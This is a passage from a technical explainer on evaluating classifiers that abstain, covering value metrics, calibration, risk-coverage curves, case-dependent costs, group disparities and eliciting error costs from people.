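| 3 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0.225 |

P is better when the penalty ω is below 3, and Q is better when it is above 3. Above about 5.7, P has to abstain on every case, while Q still has some use up to 19.

If one classifier's curve is never below another's, users can choose between them without knowing the exact penalty. Casati and colleagues say that such a classifier is "just 'better'", given unlimited test data. With a finite test set, a narrow lead could be due to chance. The result also applies only to users who fit the three-value model. X and Y have two error costs and two abstention costs, so a single curve isn't enough to choose between them. A classifier could have the higher curve because it makes fewer errors, but still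 be the worse choice for a hospital if those errors are misses.

When curves cross, one might compare the area under each, up to the penalty at which its value reaches zero. Q's area is 4.8 and P's is 2.4, even though P is better for everyone with a penalty below 3. Casati and colleagues suggest reporting separate areas for different ranges of ω. For penalties between 0 and 1, P has the larger area, 0.775 against 0.70.

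### Tests on tweets, clickbait and product reviews

Sayin and colleagues used the value metric to compare published models on six datasets. Two models detected hate speech in tweets, and four detected clickbait in Twitter posts. The other four datasets were Amazon reviews of electronics, DVDs, books and kitchen goods, which four models classified by sentiment after training on a different kind of product. These were a logistic regression, neural networks with one and four hidden layers, and multi-task tri-training, which led the public ranking for this task. Each model abstained when its reported confidence fell below ω/(1 + ω).

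On the 3,386 electronics reviews the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Value at ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 4 | ω = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-training | 0.808 | 0.616 | 0.441 | 0.148 | −0.354 |
| Logistic regression | 0.762 | 0.524 | 0.339 | 0.162 | 0.053 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.749 | 0.497 | 0.327 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.735 | 0.470 | 0.240 | −0.143 | −0.780 |

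At ω = 1 the threshold is 50%, so a model with two labels never abstains and models rank the same as they do by accuracy. At ω = 8 only the two simplest models are worth using. Tri-training was the most accurate model on all four kinds of review, but its value at ω = 8 was negative on all four. On the tweets, however, the more accurate model was better at every penalty.

Sayin and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor indicator of value. Choosing by F1 mostly led to the same models as choosing by accuracy, so it did no better.

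### Separating poor calibration from the wrong metric

A model whose threshold is set well should not have a value much below zero, because abstaining on everything would give it a value of zero. The negative values in the table therefore suggest a problem with the confidences. At ω = 8, tri-training accepted only labels with a stated confidence above 8/9, or about 89%. Its value was negative, so fewer than 89% of those labels were right.

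Sayin and colleagues repeated the comparison after temperature scaling, which makes a model's confidences more or less extreme without changing its labels. On electronics reviews with an error penalty of ω = 8, the value of tri-training rose from −0.354 to 0.112, and the value of logistic regression rose from 0.053 to 0.119. The gap between them shrank from 0.407 to 0.007. At this penalty, three reviews switching from right to wrong would be enough to account for the remaining gap.

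Their figures make it possible to calculate how much a user loses by choosing the most accurate model instead of the one with the highest value. At ω = 8 the losses are:

| Reviews | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 0.435 | 0.007 |
| DVDs | 0.894 | 0.090 |
| Books | 0.891 | 0.010 |
| Kitchen goods | 0.262 | 0.051 |

The average loss falls from 0.62 to 0.04, so more than nine-tenths of the harm came from poor calibration. The rest comes from choosing by accuracy, and recalibration doesn't remove it. After recalibration, logistic regression was the best model on all four kinds of review at penalties of 4 and above. At ω = 10, tri-training had no value on any of them, while logistic regression was worth between 0.001 and 0.127. These numbers are rough because each kind of product had only 200 validation reviews. The accuracy of the neural networks also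 differs slightly between the two sets of results, which temperature scaling can't explain.

Poor calibration can also make a model abstain too much. One of the clickbait models had a value of exactly zero at ω = 8, the same as a model that abstains on every post. Recalibration raised its value to 0.173.

Another remedy, besides recalibrating, is to try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the best. Casati and colleagues point out that any recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order of confidence then adds nothing, because it only changes the threshold value that produces the same split.

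Gupta's tests on IT requests show the benefit of tuning the threshold and the limits of recalibration. The dataset has 47,837 requests in eight categories. A logistic regression based on word frequencies cost 0.763 per request when it routed every request. The formula gives a threshold of 80%, but 60% was the best of five tried on held-out data, presumably because the model's confidences were too low. With the tuned threshold, the cost on the test requests fell to 0.472 and wrong routings fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. These figures imply that about 30% of requests went to a person.

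Gupta also asked four language models for a category and a confidence. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, was right on 46% of requests when it had a few examples in its prompt, and reported a confidence of 100% on every one. Acting on those confidences would have given a value of about −1.7. Recalibration changed the 100% to 48% throughout, so the system then sent everything to a person, for a value of zero. This put an end to the losses, but no recalibration could have produced a gain, because a constant confidence gives no hint of which labels are wrong. (The models saw only the names of the categories and at most 24 examples, so their low accuracy says little about what language models can do on this task.)

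*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) offers evidence for choosing classifiers by accuracy. It tested 84 image classifiers with various formulas for computing confidence from a network's outputs. For 58 of them, a different formula improved considerably on the standard one. With the best formula for each classifier, the ranking by accuracy was almost identical to the ranking by performance with abstention. These formulas can change which cases a classifier is most confident about, which temperature scaling can't do when there are only two labels. The classifiers were also tested on the kind of image they were trained for, whereas the review models were tested on a new kind of product. So accuracy may be a good guide when the confidences have been repaired and the data resemble the training data. However, the comparison counts all errors equally, so it doesn't apply to a case like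 X and Y.

### Shifted data

Sayin and colleagues also argue that a model's value falls when the data differ from its training data. They compared the four review models with three language models trained on far more varied text (T5, SieBERT and GPT-3). On electronics reviews, SieBERT was more accurate than GPT-3 (0.842 against 0.820), but at ω = 8 its value was lower (−0.397 against 0.127).

This comparison does not isolate the effect of shifted data, because the models also differ in size, design and training, and none was tested on both familiar and shifted data. T5 was supposed to be tested on familiar data, yet it had the lowest value of all seven models at ω = 8, −0.944. That figure equals 0.784 − 8 × 0.216, the value of a model with T5's accuracy that never abstains, so T5 must have reported a confidence above 89% on practically every review, right or wrong. SieBERT's value is also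 close to what it would be without abstentions. The comparison therefore mainly shows overconfidence again. Sayin and colleagues give no recalibrated results for the language models, so we cannot tell whether SieBERT would overtake GPT-3 after recalibration.

### When misses and false alarms have different penalties

In another experiment, Sayin and colleagues kept the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and raised the penalty for a miss from 1 to 10. They compared value with cost-sensitive error, the average cost of a model's errors when it labels every case. On electronics reviews with a miss penalty of 10, tri-training had the lowest cost-sensitive error, 1.44, but its value was −0.245. Logistic regression had a higher error, 1.75, but also a higher value, 0.282. They conclude that cost-sensitive error is a poor guide because it ignores abstention.

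The comparison is unfair to cost-sensitive error because nobody adjusted the threshold to suit the costs. As the miss penalty rises, each model's cost-sensitive error rises in a straight line, so its numbers of misses and false alarms never change. With a miss penalty of 10, calling every electronics review positive would have cost at most 1 per review, less than any of the four models did. A fair test would first have lowered the threshold to 1/11. The values are also flawed because they rest on confidences that nobody had recalibrated. X and Y show that abstention can reverse a ranking by cost even when the costs are handled correctly, but we can't tell from this experiment how often that happens.

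There is also a mistake in the formula that Sayin and colleagues give for class-dependent values. With equal penalties, their formula is coverage × (accuracy − ω × error rate), where both rates are among the cases the model labels. Multiplying by coverage turns them into shares of all cases. The class-dependent version multiplies coverage by a sum over the *numbers* of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. If these are counts of accepted labels, the cases on which the model abstains are already missing from them, and the formula counts coverage twice. If they are counts for all cases, the formula assumes that abstaining removes right and wrong labels in equal proportion, which defeats its purpose. The correct average is

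value = (sum over accepted labels of each label's value) / (number of all cases).

Mistakenly multiplying by coverage a second time could change a ranking. Suppose that out of 100 cases one model accepts 50, for a total value of 40, and another accepts 90, for a total value of 30. The first model is better, because its average value over all 100 cases is 0.40, against 0.30 for the second. Multiplying these averages by coverage gives 0.20 and 0.27, so the second model appears better.

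The published results don't seem to count coverage twice. One clickbait model, LingNet, has the same value, 0.052, at miss penalties of 8 and 10, so it was evidently abstaining instead of giving any negative labels. Its accuracy, F1 and cost-sensitive error imply that 11.7% of all posts were true positives and 6.5% were false positives. The difference is 5.2%, which matches the published value. Counting coverage twice would have given about 0.01. The thresholds are also unaffected, because the extra coverage factor is positive.

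### Error-coverage curves

Most research on abstaining classifiers sets no penalty for abstaining. It sorts the test cases by confidence, accepts the most confident ones up to some coverage, and plots the error rate among the accepted cases against coverage. This plot is called the error-coverage or risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

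The value of a classifier can be read off its curve:

value = coverage × [1 − (1 + ω) × error rate].

For a given penalty, the best threshold is the one whose coverage gives the highest value. If one classifier has a lower error rate than another at every level of coverage, its value is at least as high for every penalty. The curve of error rate against coverage depends only on the order of the cases, so it shows what a classifier could achieve with well-chosen thresholds. It would not show the harm that T5's overconfidence did at the formula's threshold.

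*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve as a primary metric, partly because coverage determines how many cases need an expensive fallback such as human review. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines this area for any loss, so the curve can also account for unequal errors. One could replace the error rate with the average cost of the accepted labels, counting 50 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm. The curve would still not reflect a difference between r1 and r0, because two classifiers with the same coverage may abstain on different numbers of sick patients.

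Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. With 100 test cases, an error on the most confident case adds about seven times as much to the area as an error on the 50th, because it makes up a large share of the accepted cases when coverage is low. They propose averaging the share of *all* cases that are both accepted and wrong instead. An error on the most confident case then counts about twice as much as one on the 50th.

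Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets. Switching from the old area to the new one changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one comparison, the method that scored better on the old area had both a lower accuracy and a worse ordering of its cases. The other method scored worse because of a few very confident errors on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

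The new area is closer to an average value. If all errors cost the same and each abstention has a fixed cost, then classifiers at the same coverage have the same total abstention cost and differ only in the share of cases that are accepted and wrong. The old area divides that share by coverage before averaging, so the share at 10% coverage counts ten times as much as it does at full coverage. That weighting would suit someone who expects to accept only a few labels.

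Neither area suits every user. For P and Q from the value-curve example, the results are:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old area (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.096 |
| New area (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| Value at ω = 2 (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.425 |

Q is better by both areas, but a user with a penalty of 2 should choose P. Anyone who has to label more than 75% of cases should also choose P, because the two error-coverage curves cross at 75% coverage.

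*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that the curve covers all review budgets but a review team has only one, so it instead measures the share of errors that end up in the team's queue. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, also notes that if the acceptable error rate is known, the coverage at that rate can be more relevant than the area. The area and performance at a single coverage can disagree. In an experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), one method had a favourable area because it did well at coverages of 50% to 70%, but it was worse at 80%, the coverage of interest.

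Areas from different papers may not be comparable either. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and tested its models on five different splits of the data, recalibrating them separately for each split. It warns that the area computed from all five sets of predictions pooled together can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas.

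An area based on error rates also doesn't reflect which errors cost more. Two classifiers whose errors have the same confidence ranks have the same area, even if one makes only misses and the other only false alarms. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the error rate with an average value in which each question has its own cost of a wrong answer. It tests 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which can't be answered properly and should be refused. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini scored higher on this measure, 0.82 against 0.73. Gemini refused 92% of the questions that should be refused, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a smaller share of such questions, the gap would narrow and might reverse.

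## What a confusion matrix leaves out

The factory's manager could have compared classifiers A and B using only their confusion matrices and the value matrix. These are enough when the decisions are already fixed, every case in a cell has the same known value, and the classifier will be used on cases like those in the test. If only the mix of classes changes, reweighting the classes corrects for it. Otherwise, two classifiers with identical confusion matrices can differ in value, and the matrices can't be used to work out which is better.

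### Confidence

Two models each label the same 1,000 cases, half of them positive. Each makes 100 misses and 100 false alarms, so each is right 80% of the time. The constant model assigns 80% confidence to every case. The varied model assigns 98% confidence to 500 cases, of which it gets 490 right, and 62% to the other 500, of which it gets 310 right. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the error penalty ω is 9, so a label is worth accepting only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. The constant model never reaches 90%, so it should abstain on every case, which gives it a value of 0. The varied model should label only its 500 confident cases, which gives it a value of (490 − 9 × 10)/1,000 = 0.4. If the models had to label every case, both would have a value of (800 − 9 × 200)/1,000 = −1, so someone who saw only the confusion matrices would probably reject both.

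Casati and colleagues call the missing property discrimination and measure it by the average squared distance between a calibrated model's confidence and one half. The constant model scores 0.09 and the varied model 0.122. The measure depends on accuracy, although they describe it as independent. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence would score 0.16, even though its confidence does not separate its right labels from its wrong ones. The measure is therefore reliable only for comparing equally accurate models. The variance of the confidences avoids this problem, since it is zero for any constant model and 0.032 for the varied one.

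Calibration error doesn't show the difference either. The usual version groups cases by stated confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Both models have a calibration error of zero. The constant model's stated confidence is 80%, and 80% of its labels are right.

As *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out, recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order can't supply the missing discrimination. A perfect ranking would put every right label ahead of every wrong one, so either of our two models could accept its 800 right labels and abstain on the rest, for a value of 0.8. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far models fall short of such a ranking. They trained three networks of different sizes to sort photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved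 the calibration of all three but hardly changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging can change which cases rank highest.

A calibrated model that discriminates better on average than another calibrated model isn't necessarily more valuable. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to recognise cancerous blood cells, describes two calibrated systems whose probabilities have the same variance. If the threshold is t, intervening gains 1 − t on a positive case and loses t on a negative one, and doing nothing is worth 0.

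| | Three-level system | Two-level system |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0% on a sixth of images, 50% on two-thirds, 100% on a sixth | 21% on half, 79% on half |
| Value at a threshold of 25% | 0.292 | 0.269 |
| Value at a threshold of 50% | 0.083 | 0.144 |

The three-level system gives two-thirds of the images a 50% chance. It gains nothing from those images when the threshold is 50%. When the threshold is 25%, intervening on them is worthwhile, and the system also rules out a sixth of the images with certainty.

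Calibrated model B is at least as good as calibrated model A for every possible decision if B's probabilities are a mean-preserving spread of A's. This means that one can turn A's probabilities into B's by splitting groups of cases with the same probability into subgroups whose probabilities differ but average to the original. The varied model meets this condition because it splits the constant model's 80% into 98% and 62%, so it is never worth less than the constant model, whatever the error penalty. To make such comparisons, an evaluator needs to record each test case's predicted probability and true class, and compute the value at every threshold a user might choose.

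### The labels behind the abstentions

An abstention row shows how many positive and negative cases a model passed on, but not how it would have labelled them. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, give the example of a company that offers a free image classifier that abstains and a paid version that doesn't. A customer who tries the free version wants to know how good the paid one is. In a simulation, two classifiers compared as follows:

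| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 55% | 62% |
| Accuracy on the cases it labels | 86% | 81% |
| Accuracy if it had to label every case | 86% | 74% |

When both classifiers can abstain, classifier 2 labels 50% of all cases correctly, slightly more than classifier 1's 47%. If neither could abstain, classifier 2 would do far worse than classifier 1, because only about 63% of the labels it withholds are right. Classifier 1's withheld labels are as accurate as the ones it gives, so abstaining doesn't improve its accuracy.

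Choe and colleagues treat the hidden labels as missing data and estimate their quality from similar cases that the classifier did label. The method requires the classifier to have some chance of labelling every kind of case. If it always abstains on one kind, its hidden labels for those cases could be arbitrarily bad and nobody would notice. For audits, they suggest requiring vendors to give their classifiers at least a small chance of answering each case. A developer who has the model can save the hidden labels instead.

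Casati and colleagues argue that the hidden labels don't matter, because a case on which the model abstains goes down the default path whatever label the model would have given it. That is right as long as the thresholds don't change and the default path remains available. If the reviewers go on strike or their fees rise, some of the hidden labels will be used.

### Costs that differ within a cell

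The threshold for refusing a card payment depends on the amount, as in Elkan's example, and so does the cost of missing a fraud. A detector that misses fewer frauds can therefore lose more money. Suppose a bank tests two detectors on ten frauds, eight of €1 and two of €500. One detector misses only the two large frauds, which costs the bank €1,000, while the other misses only the eight small ones, which costs it €8.

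Entering an average cost in the value matrix doesn't help. The average fraud here is €100.80, which would put the losses at about €202 and €806, in the wrong order. An average works only if each detector's misses are spread over small and large frauds alike. Otherwise the evaluator has to record the amount of every payment and add up the actual values case by case:

average value = (1/N) × Σ Uᵢ(dᵢ, yᵢ),

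where N is the number of cases and each case i has its own value matrix Uᵢ.

In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) use a matrix in which a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, A. Flagging any payment, fraudulent or not, costs a fixed sum c for contacting the cardholder, and letting a legitimate payment through costs nothing. By Elkan's formula, the threshold is c/(c + A − c) = c/A. If contacting the cardholder costs €10, the bank should flag a €1,000 payment once its chance of fraud exceeds 1%, and should never flag a payment below €10. In a public dataset of European card payments that they used, a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10. A detector that let all of these through would have poor recall, but the bank would lose less than if it contacted each cardholder at €10 a time.

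Höppner and colleagues trained models to minimise this cost directly and compared them with standard ones. On 31,763 payments from a large bank, the model that saved the most money had the lowest F1. On the public dataset, the models trained on cost did better on both savings and F1, so the two measures don't always conflict. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) compared several algorithms and found that those with a higher F1 tended to have slightly higher fraud costs. It also acknowledges that it priced false alarms very low. A customer whose card is repeatedly blocked may stop using it, so the cost of a false alarm may depend on how many that customer has already had.

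Recording each amount matters more for measuring value than for setting thresholds, at least in one worked example. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on the same public dataset, gives the card company a 2% commission on legitimate payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs €10, accepting a fraudulent one costs its amount plus €20, and refusing a fraudulent one costs nothing. The best threshold then falls from 33% for the smallest payments to 2% for the largest. On the test payments, the results were:

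| Policy | Profit |
|---|---|
| Accept every payment | €216,525 |
| Model with a threshold of 50% | €235,235 |
| Recalibrated model, one threshold of 19% | €238,328 |
| Recalibrated model, threshold set by amount | €238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge | €251,032 |

Varying the threshold with the amount added only €260. One more missed fraud of €240 would have erased that gain, and Probabl warns that the test set, with 246 frauds, is too small to settle such differences.

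### Rare and expensive errors

A few errors can account for most of the uncertainty in a classifier's average value. Suppose a classifier misses 3 of 100 patients with a disease and each miss costs 50, for a total of 150. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the long-run cost per 100 such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 426. Even if the classifier had missed nobody, the interval would extend to 3.6%, or a cost of 181 per 100 patients.

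In the same test, 90 of the 900 healthy patients get a false alarm. At 10 each, the false alarms cost 900 in total, with an interval of roughly 720 to 1,080. So the three misses add slightly more uncertainty than the 90 false alarms, although they cost only a sixth as much. To halve the interval for the misses, the hospital needs about four times as many patients with the disease. Testing more healthy people won't narrow it.

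The counts in a confusion matrix are enough to calculate these intervals, but shares alone are not. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator also needs to record which patients each one got wrong, because the matrices don't show whether the errors overlap. Suppose another classifier misses 6 of the same 100 patients. If it misses the same three and three more, the two classifiers disagree on three of the missed patients. If two equally good classifiers disagreed on three patients, all three disagreements would favor the same classifier a quarter of the time. If the classifiers have no misses in common, they disagree on nine patients, split 3 to 6, which is even weaker evidence of a difference.

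When several kinds of error have different costs, *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* (2014) suggests estimating an upper confidence limit for each kind, multiplying it by that error's cost, and adding the results. The total is a cautious estimate, because the errors are unlikely to reach their upper limits together. Another common method is to draw many new samples from the test cases, with replacement, and see how much the average value varies between them. This also works when costs differ from case to case, but it can't produce cases that the test set lacks. None of the frauds in Probabl's data was very large, so resampling wouldn't show how the model handles very large frauds.

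### Errors concentrated in one group

A confusion matrix for the whole population can hide a group that suffers most of the errors. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory tested the face-recognition algorithm that British police use to search their national database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. If 90% of the people searched for were white, 5% Asian and 5% Black, the overall rate would be about 0.5%, and the 10% who were Asian or Black would suffer 93% of the false identifications.

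The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

If every false identification does the same harm, the average value accounts for the total harm correctly. But it doesn't show how the harm is distributed, which may matter morally and legally. Even someone who cares only about the total has reason to look at each group separately. Suppose a model gives patients in two equal-sized groups a 20% chance of disease, when the true figure is 10% in one group and 30% in the other. The model is calibrated overall, but with a treatment threshold of 16.7%, patients in the first group are treated even though treatment does them more harm than good on average.

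Abstention can widen such gaps while the average improves, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found. Here is an invented example with 900 people in a majority group and 100 in a minority group:

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the model labels everyone | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Right, when the model may abstain | 770 of 800 (96%) | 40 of 70 (57%) | 810 of 870 (93%) |

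Most of the labels that the model withholds are wrong in the majority group but right in the minority group, because the model makes many of its minority-group errors with high confidence. The 2020 study found that abstention can still work well if the model is equally accurate on all groups before it abstains.

The remedy for evaluation is to report a separate matrix for each group, with an abstention row, and to include confidence intervals because rates for small groups are noisy. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, change the abstention rule itself. Their classifier looks for subgroups that it treats worse than otherwise similar people, and sends decisions that may be unfair to a reviewer with an explanation, even when its confidence is high. If a decision looks both unfair and uncertain, the classifier reverses the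 label without review. This saves the reviewer's time but assumes that such labels are probably wrong, which would have to be checked against the group's own error counts.

### When decisions compete for places

A confusion matrix counts cases as though the value of each decision didn't depend on the others. Suppose a model correctly flags six patients over three days, and a nurse can visit two a day. The nurse visits all six if two leave hospital each day, but only two if all six leave on the same day and can't wait, and the matrix shows six true positives in both cases.

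The harm from a false alarm also depends on who else is waiting that day, so a fixed entry in the value matrix cannot represent it.

*Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation that accounts for limited capacity by replaying patients in order of arrival. Each day a provider selects the two eligible patients with the highest predicted risk of returning to the emergency department, and patients selected earlier are no longer eligible. The simulation adds up the savings from the returns the provider prevents and subtracts the provider's wages. Singh, Shah and Vickers make a similar correction to net benefit in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, using the example of an intensive care unit with three free beds. Both approaches need information that a confusion matrix lacks, such as the number of places available and, for the simulation, each patient's predicted risk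 and time of arrival.

### Errors that the reviewer shares

Two models can have identical confusion matrices, including the abstention row, even if one refers much harder cases to a specialist. Suppose each model refers 100 patients, and the specialist mislabels 5 of the first model's patients and 30 of the second's. If each error costs 10, the specialist's errors cost 50 for the first model and 300 for the second.

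*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) shows how much a model's errors can overlap with experts' errors. Its model judged whether contracts support particular statements and got 237 of 2,091 test cases (11.3%) wrong. If experts always caught the model's mistakes, sending them exactly those cases would give a perfect result. But experts had an F1 of only 34.2% on cases that the model got wrong, which puts the combined score at 92.6%, against 88.7% for the model alone. Some of the official answers may be wrong, so the experts may be better than their F1 suggests.

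The overlap between a model's errors and experts' errors also affects which cases to refer. Even if a referral is free and all errors cost the same, a model that is 60% sure of its answer should keep a case that experts get right only half the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) notes that language models often agree on the same wrong answer, which limits how well one model can check another. If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases, both are wrong on 1% of cases when their errors are independent, but on 5% when half of each model's errors are shared.

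Showing reviewers the model's label can lead them to repeat errors they would have avoided on their own. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), on court rulings against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, found some cases in which reviewers followed the tool's wrong recommendation although reviewers without the tool had answered correctly. But the assisted reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes, and they did better than the tool alone on most of the legal requirements.

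*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a stronger AI adviser can make the team of reviewer and AI less accurate. This can happen when the two rely on largely the same evidence but the reviewer treats the AI's verdict as independent, and so counts the shared evidence twice. The paper suggests training the AI to supply what the reviewer lacks.

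A hospital can measure how much the model's errors overlap with specialists' errors by having specialists label a sample of patients without seeing the model's output, then counting how often both are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. The sample should include patients whom the model would label itself, because a change in the thresholds could send them to a specialist. If the specialists will see the model's labels in practice, the hospital needs a second sample in which they do.

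## Eliciting the values from people

The examples so far gave the numbers in their value matrices, but a real hospital or bank has to find them. It can calculate some from its accounts. For others it has to ask people, and their answers depend a good deal on how it asks.

### Adding up money and health

Direct accounting traces each decision to its consequences and prices them, as the factory did for a short-lived component in the wrong device. Lombardo and colleagues do this for a company that makes a retention offer to every customer the classifier flags as likely to cancel. They assume that the offer persuades a quarter of those who were about to leave. Suppose the offer costs $20 and a departing customer would have brought in $400. A miss then forgoes $100 in expected revenue but saves the $20, so it costs $80. A false alarm costs $20, so the ratio of the two costs is 4. If the offer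 persuaded only a tenth of leavers, a miss would cost $20 and the ratio would be 1. A wrong guess about the persuasion rate can therefore make the ratio far off even when every price is right.

In medicine, the same method counts deaths or years of life, but pain and anxiety have no natural unit.

### Standard gamble and time trade-off

Health economists place states of health on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). Two kinds of question produce the numbers.

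In a standard gamble, people choose between living in a given state of health and taking a risky treatment. For example, the state might be ten years of constant pain and tiredness, and the treatment might give ten years of full health with probability p but otherwise kill at once. Each person gives the p at which they would find it hard to choose. Someone who answers 80% gives the state a utility of 0.8, because with full health valued at 1 and death at 0, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.

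A time trade-off removes the risk. You can live for ten years with the pain and tiredness, or for fewer years in full health. How many healthy years would be just as good as the ten? An answer of seven gives a utility of 7/10 = 0.7. The two questions can easily give different utilities for the same person, because the first answer also depends on how much the person dislikes risk, and the second on how much they care about distant years.

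Multiplying each utility by the time spent in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which can be used to fill in a matrix. If a cancer found early leaves a patient ten years at a utility of 0.9 (9 QALYs), and a missed one leaves four years at 0.7 (2.8 QALYs), a miss loses 6.2 QALYs. If a false alarm means three months at 0.8 instead of 1, it loses 0.05 QALYs, so a miss is 124 times as bad.

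The weakest figure in the example is the loss from a false alarm. *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs*, a systematic review, found five studies of breast screening that estimated this loss at 0 to 0.26 QALYs. At 0.26, the ratio in the example falls from 124 to 24. At 0, a false alarm does no harm and the best policy is to recall every woman. Some of this uncertainty is factual. According to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, two European studies found that women were still worse off psychologically three years after a false alarm, while an American study found that the added anxiety had gone within a year.

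### How many false alarms is one found case worth?

An exchange-rate question elicits the ratio directly, without first eliciting utilities. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) put such questions about CT scanning for bowel cancer to 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and an "enhanced" scan found 95%, which meant one more cancer found for every 5,000 people screened. The enhanced scan also raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers increased the number of false alarms in steps to 4,250 and recorded the point at which each person stopped preferring the enhanced scan.

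The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, and the median professional accepted 1,250. Participants had learned that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, the median patient accepts 8.5 perforations for each extra cancer found, and the median professional accepts 2.5.

The patients' median of 4,250 is probably not a real exchange rate. It is also the top of the scale, so it means little more than "a great many". Of the 72 patients who completed the task, 27 would not give up detecting the extra cancer even at that rate. Everyone who accepted the top rate saw further slides stressing the harms, and 16 of 47 then changed their minds. Boone and colleagues gave those 16 the top value on the scale.

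Another test is to check what else the exchange rate implies. Suppose all 5,000 people skipped the scan and had a colonoscopy, and that colonoscopy finds every cancer. Compared with the standard scan, this would find 1.5 more cancers and cause about 4,740 more needless colonoscopies, or 3,160 per extra cancer found. That is below 4,250, so by their own exchange rate most patients should prefer colonoscopy for everyone to the scan. Perhaps they would, but it would be worth asking them before using 4,250 in a value matrix.

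The same people also answered questions about polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. For a ten-point gain in sensitivity, the median patient would give up 85 points of specificity when the target was cancer and 55 when it was polyps. These figures are not very different, but polyps are much more common in the scenarios (25% of people, against 0.2% for cancer), so the exchange rates are 4,250 false alarms for a cancer and 22 for a polyp. (The 22 should be about 16.5, because only the 3,750 people without polyps can get a false alarm.) If people were reacting to the percentages more than to the counts, most of the gap between 4,250 and 22 comes from the prevalences in the scenarios and is little evidence of how bad cancer is.

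Other surveys give very different rates. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 extra false positives per life saved. It cites one breast-screening study in which the rate was about 48 per death avoided, and another in which 63% of women thought 500 or more reasonable and 37% would accept 10,000. Boone and colleagues' rates per cancer found are many times higher than 205, even though a rate per life saved should be the higher of the two, because screening doesn't save everyone whose cancer it finds.

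People who can't name a rate may still be able to rank some crude classifiers. Lombardo and colleagues suggest this for a problem with 5% positive cases, or 19 negative cases for each positive one. Suppose a manager makes two judgements:

- Finding every positive case while mislabelling 60% of the negative ones is better than calling everything negative. One found case is then worth at least 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 false alarms.
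- Calling everything positive is worse than mislabelling 60% of both classes. It avoids 0.6 of a miss per positive case and adds 7.6 false alarms, so a miss is at most 7.6/0.6 = 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

The range that the two easy judgements give for the ratio, 11.4 to 12.7, is narrow because of the choice of 60%. With 50%, the same judgements give a range of 9.5 to 19. With 65%, they require a ratio of at least 12.4 and at most 10.2, which is impossible. Lombardo and colleagues recommend a figure from 50% to 75%, so it's worth asking with two or three figures and checking that the answers agree.

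### Searching with pairs of confusion matrices

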